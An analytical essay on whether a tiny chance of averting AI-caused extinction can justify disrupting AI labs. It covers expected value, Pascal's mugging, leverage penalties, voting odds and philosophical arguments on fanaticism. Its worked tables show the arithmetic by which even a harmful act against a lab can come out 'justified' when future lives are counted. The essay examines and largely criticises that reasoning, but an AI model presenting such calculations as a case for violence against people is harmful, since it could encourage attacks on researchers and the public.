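# Can a small chance of preventing extinction justify disrupting AI labs? Expected value, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

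## The expected-value argument for disrupting AI labs

The expected-value argument for disrupting AI labs is that artificial intelligence might end humanity, and that so many lives are at stake that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs almost any harm a protest could do to an AI company, its staff or the public. Opponents call this reasoning fanatical, meaning that it can justify an action with any chance of success, however small, if the possible benefit is large enough. Some compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone gets money from a person by promising something enormous but very unlikely. Critics attribute the argument to activists more often than activists defend it. One contributor to *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, had often heard people say that someone else's views implied the argument,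 but had never heard anyone sincerely make it.

The danger comes from AI systems more capable than any that exist today. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) describes the worry in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what else the system will do. An AI that became good enough at AI research could help build a smarter successor, which could do the same. Methods of control that had worked on weaker systems might then fail on one far beyond human ability, and people who lose control of such a system may not get a second try. AI companies also acknowledge the possibility. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, warned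 in its stock market listing documents that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

On the day of that listing, 19 November 2026, over 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor. Pho reported that police handcuffed at least four protesters for blocking the front doors, including a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, and said they would release all four with a ticket and a court date. A month earlier, a nationwide protest had brought demonstrators to the offices of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). A second group, Pause AI, rejects all illegal activity, according to *You can't trust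 violence*, a 2026 post by an advocate of reducing AI risk. Both groups condemned the attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue service has one boat. It can pick up five people for certain, or it can head for a sinking ferry, where it has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000. The certain rescue has an expected value of 5 lives, and the ferry rescue has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. Christian Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, calls the first kind of option a safe bet and the second a long shot. Someone who always ranks options by expected value would send the boat to the ferry, despite a 99% chance of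 saving no one.

Philosophers accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether people ought to rank their options this way, as expected value theory says they should. The disagreement grows sharper as the probability shrinks and the possible benefit grows. Few people would object to the ferry at odds of 1 in 100, but the case for disrupting AI labs involves odds of 1 in a billion or worse.

### The premises

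Written out in full, the argument needs more than a belief that AI is dangerous:

1. AI may cause human extinction.
2. Extinction would cost the lives of everyone now living and of everyone who would otherwise have lived later.
3. Each of those lives counts equally, whenever it occurs, and their values add up.
4. A particular act of disruption has some chance of averting extinction, and that chance is larger than its chance of causing extinction.
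5. An act is justified if its expected value is higher than that of doing nothing.

It follows that the act is justified so long as the lives it saves in expectation outnumber the lives it costs.

Academic philosophers also use these assumptions about counting lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom assumed for simplicity that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or on whether the person exists yet. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Hayden Wilkinson calls premises of this kind Impartiality and Additivity and combines them with expected value theory. Together they imply that a small probability of improving lives in the far future is better than the certainty of improving lives today, provided the future lives are numerous enough.

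These philosophers defend a ranking of prospects as better or worse. The argument for disruption needs the further claim that a person may harm others without their consent whenever the ranking favours it. Bostrom does not make that claim. He offers the reduction of extinction risk as a rule of thumb for people deciding where their altruism will do most good, and says there are clearly other moral ends. Tarsney's practical cases are similar. They involve a donor with money to give and a graduate choosing a career, neither of whom has to harm anyone. A reader could accept everything in that literature and still hold that it is wrong to injure one person for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving many.

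For the rest of the calculation, though, grant the premise. The question is then what the numbers imply.

### The formula

The net value of an act of disruption is

**net value = (chance of averting − chance of causing) × value at stake − cost of the act**

The *chance of averting* is the probability that the act prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened. The *chance of causing* is the probability that it causes an extinction that would otherwise not have happened, for instance because the protest backfires. The *value at stake* is the number of lives that would be lost to extinction. The *cost of the act* is every other harm it does, converted into lives so that it can be subtracted.

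One number is conspicuously missing. The probability that AI causes extinction whatever one protester does, the baseline risk that people in the field call p(doom), appears nowhere in the formula. To see why, sort the possible futures into four groups:

- humanity dies out whether or not the act takes place;
- humanity survives whether or not the act takes place;
- humanity survives only if the act takes place;
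- humanity survives only if the act does not take place.

If the act doesn't change whether humanity survives, it gains nothing and loses only what is sacrificed in carrying it out. Apart from that loss, its expected value depends only on its chance of averting extinction and its chance of causing it. A cut in extinction risk from 90% to 89.9999999% is therefore worth exactly as much as a cut from 10% to 9.9999999%, since both reduce the risk by one in a billion.

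The baseline risk of extinction still matters indirectly. An act can avert extinction only if extinction was otherwise coming, so its chance of doing so equals the baseline risk multiplied by the probability that the act would succeed in that case. If two people agree that this probability is one in a hundred million for a blockade, but one puts the baseline risk at 2% and the other at 90%, their chances of averting extinction are 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ (0.2 in a billion) and 9 × 10⁻⁹ (9 in a billion). These differ by a factor of 45, which is large for a disagreement about p(doom) but small compared with the other uncertainties here.

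Critics of the movement often overlook that a high probability of extinction does not by itself show how much a given act would change it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published after the attack on Altman's home, moves directly from the size of the danger to the extremity of the response. It claims that if the probability of extinction is even modestly non-trivial, a consistent utilitarian must reach alarming conclusions. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake by asking how sure parents must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. It makes no difference how sure they are, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

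The formula multiplies the value at stake by the chance of causing extinction as well as the chance of averting it, which people who use the argument tend to overlook. If an act is more likely to cause extinction than to avert it, larger stakes lower its expected value. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* uses expected value against violence on these grounds. It argues that even for someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 98%, an act that raised it to 99% would be a catastrophic loss.

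### Where the large numbers come from

Extinction today would kill about 8 billion people. Counting the people who would have lived afterwards makes the loss far larger, and a loss counted this way is called "astronomical stakes."

Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for at least another billion years and could sustain at least a billion people throughout. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He then considers cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying 10⁻⁸ by 10¹⁶ gives 10⁸, so the cut has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people. Tarsney assumes the same billion years but ten times as many people, with 10 billion lives a century, and arrives at 10¹⁷ lives.

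Both figures leave out space travel and minds that run on computers. With those included, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. He gives that number only a 1% chance of being right and still finds that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. (His own inputs in fact multiply out to 10³⁰. The conclusion hardly needs the extra ten zeros.)

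Bostrom presents these figures as estimates of how many people *could* live. They become a forecast only if we assume that humanity, once past the present danger, goes on to fill the time available. David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* opens a series on how such estimates come out too high with Bostrom's hundred-million-lives passage. A species that survives this century may perish in the next, a reason for doubt that Tarsney also discusses. But doubt alone does not make the expected numbers small. Someone who gives the 10⁵² future only a one-in-a-billion-billion chance still gets 10³⁴ expected lives, far more than the estimate that looked too high to begin with. This is an awkward property of expected value reasoning in general, since an outlandish hypothesis can dominate the sum even for people who almost entirely disbelieve it.

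### A worked example

The following inputs illustrate the structure of the argument and are not estimates of a real protest's downsides or benefits.

Suppose that blockading a lab's entrance does expected harm equal to the loss of 0.01 lives, such as a 1 in 100 chance of causing one death, and that a second act does harm equal to the loss of 1,000 lives. Suppose also that both acts have the same chance of averting extinction and no chance of causing it, an assumption that favours the argument. Each act then has positive net value if the chance of averting extinction multiplied by the value at stake exceeds the harm the act does.

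| Chance of averting | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Blockade (costs 0.01) | Far more harmful act (costs 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 8 billion (present lives) | 8 | justified | not justified |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁶ (Bostrom) | 10 million | justified | justified |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 billion (present lives) | 0.000008 | not justified | not justified |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ (Bostrom) | 10 | justified | not justified |

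At one chance in a billion of preventing extinction, the blockade saves eight lives in expectation and loses a hundredth of a life. Any view that accepts the calculation therefore favors it, even one that counts only people now alive. At the same odds, including future people changes the result for the act that causes a thousand deaths. That act has an expected net loss of 992 lives if only people now alive count, but an expected net gain of almost ten million if 10¹⁶ lives count.

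If the chance of preventing extinction is one in a million billion, saving present lives no longer justifies even the blockade, and the case for it depends entirely on people who may never be born. The far more harmful act is not justified whether or not those future people are counted.

An act's break-even point is the chance of averting extinction at which its expected benefit equals its harm. It is calculated by dividing the harm by the value at stake. For the blockade, it is about one in 800 billion if only present lives count, and one in a billion billion if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. For the act that kills a thousand people, it is one in 8 million with present lives and one in ten trillion with 10¹⁶. The argument depends on astronomical stakes only if the chance of averting extinction lies between these two limits. Above the higher limit, present lives are enough to justify the act, and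 below the lower one, even 10¹⁶ lives are not. Using Tarsney's 10¹⁷ reduces the lower limit by another factor of ten in each case.

Dossier accuses the movement of an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". This is wrong for any fixed set of inputs, because the formula limits the harm an action can justify to the expected number of lives it saves. For a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, that ceiling is 8 lives if only present people count and 10 million if 10¹⁶ people do. The accusation is much closer to the truth if 10⁵² lives count, because even a one-in-a-million-billion chance then gives a ceiling of 10³⁷ lives, far above any possible harm to people now alive.

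The table does not show a second effect, which is that the more lives are at stake, the smaller the advantage in effectiveness needed to favour a more harmful act. Expected value theory recommends only the best available act, so positive net value is not enough. If the blockade and the far more harmful act were equally likely to avert extinction, the blockade would be better in every row because it does less harm. Suppose the blockade has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If only present lives count, the harmful act would have to be about 126 times as likely to succeed to overtake it. With 10¹⁶ lives, an advantage of one hundredth of one per cent is enough. That difference is far too small for anyone to measure, yet it would offset a thousand deaths, so a person who merely *suspects* that harsher methods work slightly better would have sufficient reason, on this calculation, to use them.

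The same sensitivity weakens the most natural reply. Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence cannot prevent extinction, because if one AI company is ruined, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought, and if one researcher is removed, another makes the same discovery a few months later. Showing that a plan will almost certainly fail is usually enough to reject it, but here any remaining chance of success is multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives. If the blockade is still assumed to have no chance of causing extinction, a critic who relies on futility alone would have to show that its chance of success is below one in a billion billion, and no study of chip markets could establish that.

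## Thought experiments about muggers and long shots

The problem with that remaining chance of success is old, and Yudkowsky himself named it. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet even for a doubter. The mugger threatens a finite number of people, so the paradox doesn't depend on infinite stakes.

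The mugger's four arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high.

Yudkowsky argues that, under a formal version of Occam's razor, the threat's absurdity does not make it improbable enough to ignore. This version sets the starting probability of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a claim that takes 20 digits starts at about one in a million. But a program for a gigantic number can be very short, and one more arrow adds only a few digits to it. Each arrow the mugger adds therefore makes his story slightly less probable, while the number of victims grows by far more than enough to make up for the lost probability. Even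 if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars. He worried that an AI built to calculate expected value strictly would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger.

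### How the prize outruns disbelief

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with numbers small enough to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun proposes a trade to Blaise Pascal, who has 10 livres in his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep a promise to repay him, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal reasonably refuses, because his 1 in 1,000 estimate was for a promise of 100 livres, and he thinks the man is much less likely to produce 20,000.

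It works the second time because the mugger gets Pascal to name a probability *before* he names the prize:

1. The mugger claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.
2. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day of life.
3. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth one day in expectation, which makes an even trade.
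4. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days instead. That is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal pays.

The blockade's break-even calculation took the stakes as given and solved for the chance needed to justify it. Here the chance is given, and the mugger can always promise a prize large enough to make paying him worthwhile in expectation. To refuse consistently, Pascal would have to at least halve his probability that the mugger will deliver every time the mugger doubled the prize, however large it became.

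### A mugger who threatens extinction

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint or humanity will perish. He explains that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the brewery that makes the beer also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine, which needs another £2 to keep its electricity on.

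Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the story about the £2 one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The stranger cites Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out later anyway. This cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, but he still buys the pint. At the mugger's 20,000 days per life, a tenth of a life is about 2,000 days, although the mugger says 200.

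Including future people makes the expected value larger, but the mugger's argument hardly depends on them. Even if we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the pint saves nearly four hours of somebody's life in expectation, which is not an obviously bad use of £2. Pascal should be bothered by the one-in-a-quadrillion probability, which he gave without evidence because someone asked for a number. One in a quintillion would have felt just as sceptical and would have made the pint a thousand times less valuable. Anyone who says that a blockade has "at least" a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction is in a similar position, unless they can explain how they arrived at that figure.

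In Balfour's dialogue, the mugger then points out that every act has some chance of destroying humanity. Driving to one shop takes Pascal past an embassy, where he might crash into an envoy about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched story in favour of that shop, in which its pale blue packaging calms future politicians, and suggests that the two cancel out. The mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly, since the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide the matter. Pascal must spend his life looking for such differences, and might have to commit murder if the calculation favoured it.

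Commenters on Yudkowsky's original post had already tried the cancelling reply, arguing that the mugger might kill everyone *because* you paid him, so there was no reason to assume that paying helps. Yudkowsky answered that an agent who actually calculated the two probabilities would find some difference between them, and that any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh everything else.

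The same answer applies to someone who dismisses a blockade because it might as easily backfire as help. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the chance of averting extinction and the chance of causing it would have to differ by less than about one in a billion billion for the blockade's ordinary harms to decide the question. But a protester who cannot tell which chance is larger also cannot tell whether the calculation favours the blockade.

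### A penalty for claimed influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability we give the mugger's claim in proportion to the number of lives at stake. If one decision settles the fate of a billion people, only a handful of people can be in a position to make it, so a randomly chosen person has roughly a one in a billion chance of being the one who decides. More generally, the probability that you can decide the fate of *N* people should start at about 1/*N*. Multiplying that by *N* lives gives an expected value of about one life, whatever number the mugger names.

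In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and described a problem with it. In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The listener refuses, and the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. The listener must still disbelieve him, because no amount of evidence that fits in a human brain could overcome odds of a googolplex to one. A few days later, a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit every observation. They also imply that we could have a googolplex of descendants, so the penalty requires the listener to reject the equations too, despite the evidence for them.

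Yudkowsky's partial solution was that the listener could pay the mugger while still being almost certain that the offer is a lie. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. Seeing it raises the probability of his claim from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, and the expected number of lives saved from one to a billion. Whether the listener pays then depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever, but he had nothing better, and he thought it would need to be combined with the older penalty for complicated hypotheses.

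None of this refutes arguments about extinction. Yudkowsky supposed that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate rests with the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. Under the leverage penalty, the probability that any given being is one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Nearly all of that improbability comes from living on Earth at this early stage, and your ordinary experience of living here now is strong enough evidence to overcome it.

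He warned against applying the penalty to real charities, but a rough version shows how little it weakens the case for disruption. If we take it as given that a protester is alive now and has the same share of influence as everyone else alive, her chance of being the decisive person starts at about one in 8 billion. If only present lives count, she can expect to save one life, which is enough to justify a blockade expected to cause a hundredth of a death but nowhere near enough to justify killing a thousand people. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, she can expect to save 1.25 million, and the same calculation justifies both acts. The penalty works against a stranger who invents a number of victims, but it doesn't cancel out a future population estimated from astronomy.

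Yudkowsky came to regret the term "Pascal's mugging". He had meant it for prizes that grow faster than any reasonable penalty for complexity, and even 10⁸⁰ is too small by that standard. He thought people worried about extinction should expect to find reasonably likely ways to help, so they wouldn't need to rely on unlikely ones. Most people now use the term more loosely, for any demand for a sacrifice based on a tiny chance of a huge benefit. The charge against AI activists still needs an answer in that looser sense.

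### Is a high risk of extinction an answer?

The usual answer is that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody in the field was defending their work by citing a one-in-a-sextillion risk. The post's author would guess perhaps 1%, and notes that this is also an everyday number, since about 1% of people in the United States are in prison and about 1% have red hair.

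This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI catastrophe is as far-fetched as wizards and secret breweries. But it doesn't address the objection, raised under the post by a commenter who works in AI safety, that the risk may be large while a typical person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses that difference to build a counterexample in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026). Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven and tails sends everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley says he can make the coin land heads, and will if you give him your wallet. You put the probability that he can do this at "1 in a bajillion", but he reminds you that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be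 one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

His reply is true but irrelevant, because the baseline risk drops out of the calculation. Handing over your wallet still gets you only the same small chance that the stranger changes the result.

A very high risk of extinction can even strengthen the charge of Pascal's mugging. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* observes that if humanity's prospects are bad enough, a good outcome becomes the long shot. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 99% because nothing seems able to stop it, that is also a reason to expect a blockade to fail.

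Thornley nevertheless thinks the charge doesn't apply to work on AI safety. He argues that the situation is unsettled, and that any reader is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies and can influence them through that chain. He concludes that a reader's chance of averting catastrophe is far better than one in a bajillion.

A chain of four acquaintances shows only that influence is possible, but the argument needs a probability. The chain is also a route for persuasion. A blockade would have to work in some other way, perhaps through publicity or by raising a company's costs, so its chance of success needs a separate estimate. The analogy is also incomplete, as one commenter noted, because the stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, while people trying to avert an AI catastrophe may bring it closer.

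### One protester, a campaign and a state

Another commenter defended the usual answer, that AI risk can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk is high. The commenter argued that people who say this are often discussing what society or the US government should do, not how one person should spend a career. They assume that a government could reduce the risk substantially if it tried, and if that is true, a high baseline risk does answer the charge. The participants eventually agreed that this assumption is safe enough for a government, but that the same assumption about an individual is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

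Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, weigh the costs and benefits of a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value the benefit at $646 billion, using the lowest of the government's own values for a life and a steep discount for delay. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans alive today.

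The 1 in 1,000 figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Still, it is a million times larger than the one in a billion assumed for the blockade, and the case doesn't depend on the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley warn that an argument from the overwhelming value of future lives "overshoots", because it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept.

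A campaign falls somewhere between a state and a single protester. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people campaign for an international ban on the most dangerous AI research, and that they collectively have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a ban that prevents extinction. An organiser deciding whether to run the campaign can count that as 800,000 present lives saved in expectation, and few people would call this a case of Pascal's mugging.

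A member deciding whether to turn up on Thursday has a harder sum to do. An equal share of the campaign's chance would be one in 100 million, but her share isn't necessarily the difference she makes. If 9,999 people would do just as well, her presence adds almost nothing; if the campaign is short of a lawyer and she is one, it may add a great deal. (Whether she should instead judge her act as part of the whole is a problem for any rule that ignores small chances.)

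It is therefore a mistake to defend a protester's act with the argument that works for a state. A government can fairly defend a treaty or a safety budget by saying that the risk is 10%, so this is no mugging. Someone chained to a door who says the same leaves out the only probability her act depends on, which is the chance that the act itself makes the difference. The omission matters more as the act gets worse, because a government with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing catastrophe can act through laws and spending, while someone planning serious violence has only the much smaller chance that the violence will prevent it.

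### The comparison with voting

In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Robert Wiblin put the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only ten or a hundred times smaller, with a far larger benefit if they succeeded. People may doubt that a campaign is worth joining, he wrote, but nobody rejects it merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. He saw no point between the two cases at which we should stop trusting expected value.

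The odds that a single vote will decide an election are even longer. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated them a week before the 2008 presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, while voters in the closest states, such as New Mexico and Virginia, had a chance of about 1 in 10 million.

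So Wiblin is right about the odds. Someone who thinks voting can be worthwhile because it might decide an election cannot reject a protest *just* because its chance of success is one in 60 million. Like protest, voting also depends on many people doing something that would be nearly useless alone.

Voting and disrupting AI labs differ first in how the odds can be estimated. No presidential election has ever come down to one vote, but *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed that forecasting models can use past data to estimate the chance that one will. Polls and earlier results indicate how close the count will be, and the rules determine what one more ballot would change. There is no comparable record of averted AI catastrophes, and no rule determines how many blockades it would take to stop a company. Wiblin's estimate for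 a volunteer spans a factor of 100, even though volunteers are much easier to study than people trying to prevent extinction.

The direction of a vote's effect is also known. In an ordinary two-way race, one more ballot for a candidate cannot lower that candidate's total, whereas a protest can backfire and hurt its own cause.

The most important difference is how the stakes and the odds move together. Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) proves that in a single-level election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters. The proof assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter, but the result also affects more people, and the two roughly cancel. Suppose the better candidate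 would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. At odds of 1 in 60 million, a vote is then worth $500 to the country as a whole. That is a good reason to spend an hour in a queue, and the value would be about the same in a country ten times the size.

Elections have something like Hanson's penalty built in, but extinction doesn't once we count the people who might live later. Going from 8 billion lives to 10¹⁶ multiplies the value at stake by more than a million without changing the protester's chance of success. The expected value of voting therefore stays modest and justifies modest sacrifices, while the expected value of protesting grows whenever we raise our estimate of the future population.

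Voters also give up an hour of their own time, while a blockade takes up other people's. Wiblin was defending careers and campaigning, and his comparison applies most easily to a lawful march, where protesters give up a free afternoon for a small chance of success. It does much less to justify injuring a researcher, since most people who would queue for an hour for a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election would not break a poll worker's arm for the same odds.

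## Formal arguments for and against fanaticism

Most people accept long odds when they vote but reject them when Pascal's mugger offers a deal, and few can say exactly why. Philosophers have tried to give a more exact answer with proofs that start from principles of choice almost everyone accepts. These proofs reach opposite conclusions about whether a person who follows such principles has to take the mugger's deal once the prize is large enough.

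### The definition

Fanaticism is the thesis that for every good outcome *x* and every probability *p* above zero, there is a finite prize *y* so large that a chance *p* of getting *y* is better than getting *x* for certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, pairs this positive version with a negative one. For every loss *x* and every probability *p* above zero, there is a loss *y* so terrible that suffering *x* for certain is better than running a risk *p* of suffering *y*.

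Russell gives an everyday example of the second kind of choice. Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and she might have Covid. Most people would do the same. Negative fanaticism extends her reasoning to any probability, however small, provided the harm is bad enough. Tarsney expects many people to find this easier to accept than positive fanaticism.

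Extinction partly fits both forms of fanaticism. It would kill everyone now alive, but that harm is fixed at about 8 billion deaths, and fanaticism requires stakes that can keep growing as the probability shrinks. In the argument about AI, the stakes that can grow are the number of people who would live later if humanity survived. Those lives would be a gain, so the positive form fits better, and Russell uses Bostrom's argument about extinction risk as his example of it.

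Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks the value of lives adds up without limit is a fanatic. They will prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize to a sure thing whenever the prize is worth more than a billion times as much. But a person can reject expected value theory and still be a fanatic, and the most interesting arguments for fanaticism don't assume the theory.

### Fifty thousand trades

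*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) opens with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. That seems an excellent trade, so the person accepts, and the devil offers another on the same terms. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

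| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades in an hour, the person holds an almost worthless ticket and dies that night, though no single trade looks like the mistake.

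There are only three possible responses. The first is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism, or "recklessness" as Beckstead and Thomas call it. The second is to say that the person should have refused at least one of the trades. They call this "timidity", because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third is to say that every trade was an improvement and yet the last ticket is worse than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone with such preferences would pay a little for each new ticket, pay again to get the first one back, and then be willing to repeat the same trades.

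Beckstead and Thomas leave transitivity to others and examine the problems with the remaining answers. Timidity is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose that a machine has a 10% chance of running, and that it will save 1,000 people if it runs. A timid theory might hold that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now modify the machine so that when it runs, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is plainly better. Modify it again, so that it saves 100,000 people in the good case and 998 in the bad case. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Every modification was an improvement, but the timid theory ranks the final machine no higher than the original.

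Theories that avoid fanaticism by capping the value of happy life have a further problem, which arises even when no probabilities are small. Suppose 10 billion happy years are already very close to the cap. One fair coin toss gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a capped theory, the first toss can be better, because the extra second of misery outweighs the little value that the extra happy years can add.

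### Wilkinson's defence

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) retells the sequence of trades with lives saved instead of years. Wilkinson doesn't think this settles the matter, because an opponent can refuse one of the trades and consider that a minor drawback. His other arguments are meant to show that rejecting fanaticism has more serious drawbacks.

He admits that he intuitively recoils from fanaticism, but he gives reasons to distrust that intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people instinctively treat 1% as zero, their instincts are a poor guide to one in a billion. This is fair, but it weakens the devil's case too. The trades are attractive only because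 of another instinct about a small number, that a 0.1% cut in probability is negligible.

Wilkinson's next argument is a dilemma for anyone who denies fanaticism. They must accept that for some odds, say one in a trillion, and some number of lives, say 1,000, no prize at those odds is better than saving the 1,000 people for certain. Wilkinson asks how they would compare the same long shot with saving just one person.

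You might say that a chance of saving enough lives would be better than saving the one. But if you multiply all the numbers of lives in that choice by 1,000, you have to give the opposite answer, even though the odds are the same and the stakes have grown in proportion. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent if each additional life is worth as much as the last.

Or you might say that no prize at one-in-a-trillion odds is better than saving one person for certain, or than any certain good, however small. Then in any series of probabilities from certainty down to one in a trillion, no matter how close together, there must be two neighbours where no prize at the lower probability is better than even the most trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise the devil could lead you from certainty to one in a trillion through a series of trades, each for something better. Between those neighbours, you can't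 prefer a number of lives with ten billion zeros to a trivial good that is more likely by a margin nobody could detect. You would also need to know probabilities with unlimited precision to tell which side of the gap between them you were on.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

It would be odd if a donor had to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, since nothing anyone does today can change how well people lived then. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism can't avoid implications like this. If there is a cap on total value, how much a new benefit counts depends on how close the world already is to the cap, and past lives are part of the total. Two donors with identical options might therefore have to choose differently because ancient Egyptians were happier in one donor's world than in the other's.

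An opponent can rule this out by holding that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. But then the ranking has to depend on how uncertain the donor is about Egypt. The proof uses stochastic dominance, a principle nearly everyone in the debate accepts, which says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. With the right kind of wide uncertainty about the past, a long shot can dominate a safe bet that it wouldn't dominate without that uncertainty.

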